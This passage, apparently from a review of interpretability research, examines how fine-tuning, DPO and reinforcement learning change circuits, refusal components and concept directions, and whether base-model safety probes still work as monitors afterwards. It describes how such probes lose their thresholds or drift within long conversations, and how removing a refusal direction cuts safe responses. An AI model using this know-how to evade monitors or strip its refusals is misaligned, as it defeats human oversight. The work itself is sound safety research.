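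That experiment doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in four models. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO, then measured the fall in toxicity. The fall was 24% of DPO's full effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. With a stricter definition of a toxic neuron, the share in Gemma was 0.4%.

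Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small changes in activation throughout the MLP layers. Toxicity can fall when neurons whose output points in the toxic direction become less active, or when neurons whose output points the opposite way become more active. Yang and colleagues divided each kind by whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gave four groups. By their toxicity scores, setting all four groups to their post-DPO activations reproduced about 85% of the reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma. It exceeded the reduction in the other two models, unsurprisingly, because the groups left out neurons whose changes increased toxicity. The four groups together contain slightly more than half of all MLP neurons, too many to identify a specific location for the change.

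The old ability survives both under Jain's wrappers and after DPO, but the new behaviour comes from different places in the two cases. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that DPO spreads small changes across the network because it penalises departures from the original model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and can make large changes in a few late layers.

### When the model has to learn something new

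The early results may also reflect the choice of tasks. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that GPT-2 already gets about 98% of indirect-object sentences right, so fine-tuning can do little except strengthen what the model already does. They instead fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem that it handled poorly. On sums with numbers up to 300, for example, its accuracy rose from 18% to 78%.

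At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much every connection between components mattered and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then counted the components and connections that entered or left the circuit between checkpoints, as a share of those in the initial circuit. On three tasks, this share was two to three times as large for connections as for components. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly forms a new circuit by reconnecting old components.

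Part of that gap may come from how components are counted. If a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does, the set of components will change less than the set of connections even when the changes are random. A developer who listed only the important heads and layers would still have missed a large change in the connections between them.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, report that circuits change substantially even when the model has already mastered the task. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on five tasks and measured each connection's effect on the output, $I$, by altering it. The distance between the circuits before and after is the sum of the changes over all connections:

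$$\text{distance}=\sum_{i\to j}\left|I_{\text{before}}(i\to j)-I_{\text{after}}(i\to j)\right|$$

Throughout training, connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLP layers. The researchers call this migration, but their measure doesn't distinguish migration from strengthening. If every connection in a circuit doubled its effect, the measured distance would be large even though nothing had moved. Chhabra and colleagues found this kind of strengthening in GPT-2.

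A practical test in the same paper is more informative. Some developers locate the components behind a skill and train only those, hoping to leave other abilities intact. Chen and colleagues trained only the 800 components most important for arithmetic in Mistral-7B and compared this with training 800 random ones. Both did better than training everything, but the chosen components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Accuracy improved considerably when they instead chose components from the circuit found after a full round of fine-tuning. So the components important for arithmetic before fine-tuning were a poor guide to those the model needed in order to improve.

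In practice, nobody has the later circuit in advance, so three of the same researchers tried to predict it. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, begin with a brief trial run on 1% of the training data at 1% of the normal learning rate. The trial changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$. They then estimate how important each part of the network, $a$, will be after full training:

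$$E_{\text{after}}(a)\approx E_{\text{now}}(a)+\tfrac12\left[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

$E_{\text{now}}$ is the part's current effect on the output, $S$ is the rate at which that effect changes as the weights change, and $K$ is how many times further than the trial the full training will go. The formula multiplies the average of the starting and ending rates by the distance, then adds the result to the current effect. Suppose a part has an effect of 1 now, and a step the size of the trial would raise it by 0.01 at the start and by 0.03 at the end. With $K=100$, its predicted effect is $1+\tfrac12(0.01+0.03)\times100=3$. The part would overtake another whose effect is 2 now and doesn't change. The method assumes that full training continues in roughly the direction of the trial, and the researchers average over ten values of $K$ because they don't know how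 far training will go.

They tested the predictions on Mistral-7B by training only the 20% of weights with the highest scores. (They call each weight a "neuron", so their "neuron-level" results are about single weights.)

| Weights allowed to change | Accuracy on logic | Accuracy on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69% | 16% |
| Random selection | 88% | 44% |
| Most important before training | 87% | 56% |
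| Most important after the trial run | 93% | 87% |
| Predicted to be most important after full training | 99% | 99% |

On logic, training the weights that were important beforehand worked no better than training random ones. On language tasks, all five choices of weights ended at 94 to 96%, so the choice hardly mattered. On arithmetic with more digits or more steps, the weights chosen before training or after the trial run did much worse as the problems got harder, while the predicted ones declined less. This suggests that an old location is least useful when training has to change the model most. But these scores measure training success, so they are only indirect evidence of any shift in location. The 16% from training all the weights is also oddly low, so the training settings may have suited the restricted methods better.

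### Instruction tuning keeps the heads but replaces many neurons

Instruction tuning trains a base model to answer requests. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and checked whether it answered from the prompt or from memory. The base models followed the prompt in 65 to 87% of cases, and the tuned models did so in 22 to 37%.

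Despite this large change in behaviour, eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same before and after tuning. Pandere and colleagues searched for these heads separately in each model, which avoids the weakness of rerunning an old circuit. Ablations in the base models confirmed that the heads mattered. Ablating the five heads that most favoured the prompt reduced prompt-following by 31 to 83 percentage points, while ablating five random late-layer heads changed almost nothing. The most important connections overlapped less than the heads, at 0.39 to 0.61.

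*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B. The ten early heads that most strongly carry a user's stated opinion had an average effect of 0.116 in the tuned model, compared with 0.051 in the base model. The heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed. In both studies, tuning changed how strongly existing heads acted. Pandere and colleagues expect probes and other tools built on a base model to carry over to its tuned version, but a concept's direction may change even if the heads match.

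The set of important neurons is less stable. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) lists the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks in base and tuned models. For refusal, the two lists shared only 17 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 28 in Qwen2.5-3B. The highest overlap for any task was 58, for recalling capital cities in Qwen. The neurons remained concentrated in the same late layers, so it was still true after tuning that refusal depends on the last few layers, but the base model's list of refusal neurons was mostly wrong for the tuned model.

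The result also depends on which neurons and which model family are studied. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) tracks "keystone" neurons, a small set with an unusually large effect on the whole model. Most of them stayed in this set after instruction tuning in Llama 3 and two Qwen families, but tuning replaced many of them in Gemma 3.

The amount of change also depends on the training stage. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), the ranking of neurons by importance changed mainly during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. The median correlation between the rankings before and after this stage was 0.97 in one model and 0.85 in the other. In later stages, including DPO, it stayed above 0.99. However, many of the top 200 neurons can change even when the correlation over all neurons is high. Both models are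 also mixtures of experts, a design whose important neurons were also more stable during pretraining. The result fits the toxicity studies, in which DPO changed behaviour with very small changes to the weights.

### Refusal depends on how the model learned it

The components that produce refusal may depend on how developers taught it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with each of three methods. The first was plain supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to imitate safe answers. The second was supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that, unlike DPO, doesn't compare the model with its original version.

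All three methods made the models safer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 66% to 34% with plain fine-tuning, to 7% with reasoning and to 1% with ORPO. To see which components were responsible, the researchers swapped activations between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and measured the effect on refusal.

In Llama, the largest effect after plain fine-tuning came from an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal (−0.33). After training with reasoning, it came from the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal (+0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP layers. In Gemma-2-9B, plain fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly over the components tested, while training with reasoning concentrated it in a few MLP layers. In Qwen3-8B, MLP layers dominated after all three methods, but the main one promoted refusal after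 plain fine-tuning and ORPO and suppressed it after training with reasoning.

A developer therefore can't assume that components found in one safety-tuned model will do the same job in another model trained from the same base, which also complicates any plan to protect refusal by freezing them. It is less certain how much of the difference comes from the training method. Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched, but ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other two methods used 20,000. They also used the same random seed throughout, so they didn't measure how much two models trained by the same method would differ. When they resampled their prompts, Gemma's component rankings correlated at only 0.45 after plain fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. The rankings were steadier for Llama (0.63 to 0.81) and Qwen (0.79 to 0.90), so the differences between methods in those two models are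 better evidence.

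## Concept directions and probes before and after fine-tuning

A probe reads the residual stream, to which every component contributes, so it may keep working after fine-tuning has changed which heads or neurons produce a concept. It may also fail when the same components still produce the concept, if they now write it along a different direction. This matters in practice because probes are monitors that take little work to train. A developer can train one to detect harmful requests with a few hundred labelled prompts, and would save more work by training it once on a base model and reusing it on every model derived from it.

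### Measuring how far a direction has turned

Researchers usually run the same prompts through the model before and after training, compute the difference of means at the same layer each time, and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{before}}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{\text{after}}}{\|\mathbf{r}_{\text{before}}\|\,\|\mathbf{r}_{\text{after}}\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the direction has not turned, 0.87 means it has turned by 30 degrees, and 0 means it has turned by 90 degrees. The comparison makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each coordinate of the stream has a counterpart in the tuned model. Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers usually have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03, so even a direction that has turned by 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.5) is still much closer to the original than a random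 direction would usually be.

The angle between a concept's directions before and after fine-tuning depends on how each coordinate is scaled. Suppose the direction is (10, 1) before training and (10, −1) afterwards. The cosine is 99/101, or 0.98, so the angle is only 11 degrees. But if activations typically vary by 10 in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second, dividing by those amounts gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that cosines without rescaling ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within one model, depending on which prompts went into the averages. Tsatsos therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations.

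The angle between a concept's directions before and after fine-tuning also needs a baseline, because fine-tuning may turn every direction by a similar amount. The researcher gets this baseline by measuring the same angle for control directions, which are computed in the same way but from labels unrelated to the concept, such as whether a prompt is long or short.

### Why a probe can survive a turn

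A linear probe's score is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activations, $\mathbf{w}$ is the weights and $b$ is a constant, so only the position of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\mathbf{w}$ affects the score. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts form two round clouds with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 2 apart along $\mathbf{w}$. If training rotates the line between the centres by 30 degrees without changing its length, the separation along the old probe's $\mathbf{w}$ falls to $2\cos 30^\circ = 1.73$, or 87% of the original separation.

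The usual measure of a probe's performance is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For clouds like these with separation $d'$, the AUC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Turn | Separation the old probe sees | AUC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.92 |
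| 17° | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| 35° | 1.64 | 0.88 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |

A turn of 30 degrees thus lowers this probe's score by only 0.03, and it may not lower it at all. If the difference between the centres was (2, 0), training could turn it by 30 degrees into (1.73, 1) or into (2, 1.15). In the second case, training has added a new component and left the old one unchanged, so the old probe works as well as before, although a new probe could do better.

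However, AUC does not change if training moves every prompt's activation by the same amount along $\mathbf{w}$. All the scores rise together, so harmless prompts may now exceed the probe's alarm threshold.

### Reusing a probe on distilled and chat models

Tsatsos tested probe reuse on four base models and two successors of each. One successor was a distilled reasoning model, which the company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger model R1. The other was the chat model made by the base model's own developer. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The test prompts were always of types left out of the probe's training data.

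| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: turn | Distilled: change in AUC | Chat: turn | Chat: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probes worked about as well as before. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. New probes trained on each of the eight successors also scored higher than the base model's probe did on the base, which makes the gains less surprising. Small losses are still possible, since the uncertainty on XSTest allows a drop of 0.045 for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty is larger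 because the test rounds share most of their training prompts.

How far the concept direction turned did not predict the change in AUC. In the distilled models, the old probe kept 88 to 98% of the separation achieved by a new probe, more than the 82 to 86% expected from the angles alone. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn was at right angles to the probe's weights, so it didn't affect the probe's output. This finding is tentative because there were only four distilled models and the chat models did not show the same pattern.

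Tsatsos also computed 38 control directions for the distilled models. Thirty-five came from splitting the eight groups of XSTest prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three separated prompts by length, by whether they began with "How", and by whether they contained a capitalised word after the first word. These directions turned by similar amounts. The safety direction turned slightly more than the directions from all 35 splits in three model families and slightly less in the fourth. The prompt-length direction turned more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation seems to have turned the whole space of activations to a similar degree, with no special effect on safety.

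A probe that still works after fine-tuning is useful only if it was a good detector before. On XSTest, the best classifier that used only short character sequences from the prompt had an AUC of 0.728, far below the probes. On OR-Bench, it scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, with almost no advantage left for Llama's probe. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

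After distillation, the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of those harmless prompts, although their AUC had hardly changed. We'd expect this if distillation had raised the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together. A threshold can also fail on the original model when the prompts change. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, and it caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Developers can therefore expect a reused probe to rank prompts about as well as before, but they will need labelled prompts from the new setting to choose a threshold.

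### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The distilled models learned by imitating examples, as in supervised fine-tuning. Many developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and a program checks the answers. In GRPO, a common version, the model gives several answers to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6.

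Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on mathematics or programming and measured 15 kinds of behaviour that the training had not targeted, including refusal, truthfulness and willingness to accept shutdown. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores about as often as it lowered them, so the models' behaviour changed without becoming consistently worse.

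To look for matching internal changes, Elcock and colleagues computed differences of means for seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction), self-awareness, power-seeking, and coordination with other AI systems. They then divided the length of each difference after training by its length before:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{pos}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{neg}}\|_{\text{after}}}{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{pos}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{neg}}\|_{\text{before}}}$$

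Supervised fine-tuning pulled the averages closer together for several concepts, especially refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning mostly left the distances unchanged. Across the trained checkpoints, the ratio correlated with the change in behaviour for all seven concepts. It was weakest for coordination (0.57) and strongest for power-seeking (−0.95), and for refusal the correlation was 0.81. Since the sign varies between concepts, a monitor would need data from earlier training runs to determine whether a shrinking distance is good or bad. The evidence is also weaker than the number of points suggests, because checkpoints from the same run resemble one another.

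The ratio can't detect rotation. If a direction turned by 90 degrees and kept its length, the ratio would be 1 and the old probe would be useless. It's also unclear how much of the contrast is due to reinforcement learning itself. The supervised runs had more than twice as many steps, at two to four times the peak learning rate, and the reinforcement-learning runs included a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. When Elcock and colleagues added a strong penalty of this kind to supervised fine-tuning in two of the models, the average change across their more detailed measures fell from 4.68 points to 2.29.

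### A conflicting result on reinforcement learning

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a far larger internal change. Nabi computed the direction that separates 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions, first in Qwen3-0.6B and then in a public version of the model that others had trained with GRPO on school mathematics. Over the 28 layers, the cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453, a turn of 63 degrees. The lowest value was 0.173, or 80 degrees, near layer 15. The average cosine between the weights of probes trained on each model was almost the same, at 0.445.

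In both models, a probe separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. Nabi concludes that the information survived while its direction changed. However, Nabi trained a new probe for each model and didn't test the old model's probe on the new model. The task was also easy, since a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.99.

Other results point to much smaller changes. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos examined one checkpoint trained only by reinforcement learning for each of the four base models. The safety direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the original direction, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos kept less complete records of this run and left it out of the main results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) follows the entries of one fixed feature dictionary through 13 GRPO checkpoints. The change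 was gradual, concentrated in about ten entries, and greatest in the late layers.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also reports consistently small angles after reinforcement learning, and less change than after supervised fine-tuning. But those angles are between subspaces, and a single direction can rotate a lot within a subspace that stays fixed, like an arrow turning on a sheet of paper.

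Elcock's result doesn't contradict Nabi's either, because the ratio doesn't measure rotation. Nabi's result does directly conflict with Tsatsos's, and three obvious explanations don't resolve the conflict.

- **Training length.** The *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*, which describes the checkpoint that Nabi used, gives the final checkpoint the number 180. That is about as long as Elcock's runs of 150 to 200 steps. The training raised test accuracy only from 56.3% to 60.7%. Tsatsos doesn't say how long the other checkpoints had trained, so length could still matter, but Nabi's was a short run with a modest effect.
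- **Layer.** Nabi found the largest turns in the middle of the network, where most of Tsatsos's probes also read. Even in Nabi's first layer, the activations for the same prompt had an average cosine of 0.987 before and after training, compared with at least 0.9998 in Tsatsos's run.
- **Estimator.** Both studies used differences of means. Nabi's formula doesn't rescale the coordinates, but in Tsatsos's distilled models rescaling made the cosines lower, so it would probably not close the gap.

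Nabi and Tsatsos read the activations at different positions, which may have contributed to the difference in their results. Nabi used the last token of a formatted prompt, where a model is about to begin its answer, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text. Reinforcement learning that changes how answers begin might affect the activations more at that last token.

Nabi's two models may have differed by more than reinforcement learning. In the last layer, their activations for the same prompt had an average cosine of 0.49. Tsatsos's distilled models, which had trained on hundreds of thousands of long answers, stayed at 0.79 to 0.96. It would be surprising if 180 steps of reinforcement learning had moved a model so much further. Qwen released this size both as a pretrained model and as a chat model, and the public checkpoint started from the chat model. Nabi calls the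 comparison model the "base" but doesn't make clear which release it was. If it was the pretrained one, the measured difference includes all the effects of Qwen's instruction tuning. Nabi also ran that model in a custom implementation, so differences in code might have added to the gap.

Running both models through the same code, with the exact starting model and some control directions, would settle most of this. Until someone does that, Nabi's study is weak evidence that reinforcement learning rotates directions.

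### Feature dictionaries carried from base to chat models

Probes and differences of means test one chosen concept at a time, while a sparse autoencoder's dictionary covers thousands of directions, called features. If a base model's dictionary also describes the chat model well, most of the directions the chat model uses were already available in the base model.

In an early test, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, 2024) replaced the activations of a chat model's middle layer with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of the performance and the chat model's own dictionary 99.01%. Using the base model's dictionary on the chat model also worked for a small Qwen model but failed for the first version of Gemma 2B. The researchers had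 to exclude activations of extreme size, which made up less than 1% of the total.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models at three depths. The share of variation that the base dictionary did not explain rose by 7 to 8 percentage points on chat models. About 5 of those points also appeared when the base model processed chat conversations, so most of the rise came from the text rather than the fine-tuning.

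Similar activations can't fully explain this success. On 13 to 17% of tokens, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, and the base dictionary still described the chat activations reasonably well. Yet only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model on such a token were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this "feature drift", where the directions stay available but fine-tuning changes when the model uses them. Similarly, the toxic neurons in GPT-2 kept their output vectors while their activity fell.

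Their main example is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They selected the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate its refusal direction. The combined direction had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true one, but removing it from the residual stream cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, the same effect as removing the true direction. They then selected a second set of 64 features by their activity in the base model. Only five features were in both sets, and removing the direction built from the second set left about 70% of responses safe. A developer who looked for refusal in the base model would have found mostly the wrong features, even though the right ones were in the same dictionary.

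Fine-tuning may also create directions that the base dictionary lacks. Researchers look for these with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models at once, and earlier studies had found entries that seemed to exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two problems with this method. Because of them, an entry that seems to exist only in the chat model may be an artefact of how the crosscoder learned, and earlier counts of "new" concepts are probably too high.

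### Directions can move within a single conversation

A concept's direction can also change while the weights stay fixed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They included prompts that told the model to give the opposite answer to every question, so that the probe had to detect whether an answer was true and not just whether the model was about to give it. Then they replayed a conversation in which an AI system comes to describe itself as conscious.

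The probe kept working on basic science questions throughout the conversation. But on questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, it came to score the answers labelled false as more factual than those labelled true. A second conversation, in which the AI system ends up calling itself a god, had the same effect. Science-fiction stories that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be taking on a role that the conversation suggests.

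A concept's direction can change from one layer to the next. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, told Llama-3.1-8B either to answer honestly or to lie, and computed the direction from false to true statements under each instruction. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, at right angles in the middle layers, and almost opposite near the end. When the researchers copied the activity of a few attention heads from the lying runs into the honest ones, the direction and the answers changed together.

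These shifts are larger than any that Tsatsos measured after fine-tuning, so a comparison between two models has to hold the context constant. Even identical prompts may not be enough, because training may have taught a model to treat a prompt as a different kind of task. The direction may then turn because the model is doing something that the old model would also have done under other instructions. A developer who tests a probe only on single questions won't learn whether it still works forty messages into a conversation.

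### Reading a concept and steering with it

A reused probe works only if harmful and harmless prompts still differ along the old direction. Steering also requires the later layers to respond to an added vector as they did before, which a cosine can't establish. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) adds several vectors, one at a time, to an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B and counts how often the model gives in to a biasing cue in the prompt. Without steering, the rate was 18%. Adding the average shift that supervised fine-tuning caused on multiple-choice questions raised the rate to 87% or 88%, depending on the layer. The shift that the same fine-tuning caused on other prompts had a cosine of about 0.7 with that vector but raised the rate only to 28%. A third vector, with a similar cosine of 0.64 to 0.72, raised it to between 53% and 62%.

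Some evidence suggests that probes transfer between models more reliably than steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker showed that the best probe direction for truthfulness or sentiment is rarely the best one for steering. They also transferred both kinds of direction between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. These models don't share coordinates, so the researchers first fitted a linear map between the residual streams on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker treat this as a tendency because nine of the cases were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance.

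In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found similarly uneven transfer between smaller and larger models of the same family. Probes carried over with little loss, but steering vectors that make a model answer in another language worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Both studies had to fit a map between the two models, which isn't necessary for a base model and its fine-tuned successor, so some of the loss in steering may come from the map.

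In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that whether a direction stays the same depends on the concept. The truthfulness direction was very similar in both, and the base model's direction could also be used to change the post-trained model's behaviour. The refusal direction differed, and the base model's direction had only a limited effect on the post-trained model. This is compatible with Tsatsos's result, because the labels in that study describe the requests, and it didn't measure whether any model refused them. A base model's direction can still identify harmful requests in the chat version even if it gives a developer little control over whether that model refuses them.

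## How a network's output survives the ablation of a component

In self-repair, later components partly make up for an ablated one. This makes it harder to tell where a concept is located, because researchers often decide which components carry a concept by ablating them and measuring the damage. An important component can look unimportant if the rest of the network compensates for it.

### Direct and total effects

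A component's direct effect leaves out the responses of later components, and its total effect includes them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define both as changes in the logit. With the sign reversed, so that a helpful component has a positive effect, the definitions are

$$\mathrm{TE}=\pi(x)-\pi(x\mid A=\tilde a)$$

$$\mathrm{DE}=\pi(x)-\pi(x\mid A=\tilde a,\ M=m(x))$$

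Here $\pi(x)$ is the token's logit on prompt $x$, $A$ is the component's output and $\tilde a$ is the replacement. In the second formula, the researcher also holds all other components, $M$, at their ordinary outputs $m(x)$.

Researchers usually read the direct effect off the residual stream. The final stream is a sum of component outputs $\mathbf{c}_i$, and the network divides it by a scale $S$, proportional to its length, before it computes the logits. Leaving out constants, the logit of a token with output vector $\mathbf{u}$ is

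$$\text{logit}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_i \mathbf{c}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}$$

If $S$ stays fixed, each component's direct effect is simply its own term in this sum, minus whatever the replacement adds.

We might expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components that rely on it. Often it is smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2. If nothing else had changed, the logit would have fallen by 0.5, so changes elsewhere must have added 0.3:

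$$\text{self-repair}=\mathrm{DE}-\mathrm{TE}=0.5-0.2=0.3$$

A researcher who ranked heads by ablation alone would put this head below one with a direct effect of 0.3 and no self-repair, even though this head contributes more to the intact network's answer.

The difference can also be negative. If ablating the same head lowered the logit by 0.8, later components must have worked less well without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Some later components may compensate while others break, so the formula gives only the net effect.

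### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while checking their indirect-object circuit for missing parts. They ablated all three name mover heads at once, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%. They then searched the ablated network for the heads with the largest direct effects and kept the top eight, which they called backup name movers.

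These eight backup heads did not all behave the same way in the intact network. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in more detail. On their prompts, ablating the three name movers reduced the lead from 2.57 logits to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise mattered, they ablated the name movers again but held the backup heads at their ordinary outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 logits the backup heads had added, perhaps because other components adjusted in turn. Ablating the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the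 sum of their separate effects.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible for this self-repair. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, which favors components that can compensate for one another. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they left open whether self-repair occurs outside this one task.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues answered both questions in 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and followed the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest. Their procedure had three steps:

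1. They ran the model normally and recorded how much each attention layer and each MLP layer contributed directly to that logit.
2. They ran it again with one layer's output replaced by the same layer's output on a different prompt. They repeated this with 15 other prompts and averaged the results, because single replacements gave noisy measurements.
3. They recorded every later layer's direct contribution again and subtracted the original value. The sum of these differences is the compensation.

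In their first examples, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The model was trained without any form of dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it could still have encouraged the backup heads in GPT-2.

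Across all the prompts, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, so removing a layer that had contributed 1 logit lowered the output by only about 0.3. Compensation was closely proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect, especially at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The pattern did not hold for the early layers, which had almost no direct effect but large total effects when ablated, or for the last layers, which had few later layers to compensate for them.

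Much of the compensation came from late MLP layers. These layers normally lower the logit of the leading token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When they ablated an attention layer that promoted this token, the MLP layers lowered its logit less. The MLP layers' share of the response grew with the depth of the ablated layer, and at layer 23 they accounted for nearly all of it. The 92% therefore mostly reflects reduced erasure rather than another attention layer replacing the ablated one.

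A made-up example shows why the distinction matters for location. In both rows of the table, an early layer adds 1 logit to the output, and ablating that layer lowers the output by 0.3 logits.

| Kind of response | Early layer, intact | Later layer, intact | Sum | Early layer, ablated | Later layer, ablated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reduced erasure | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

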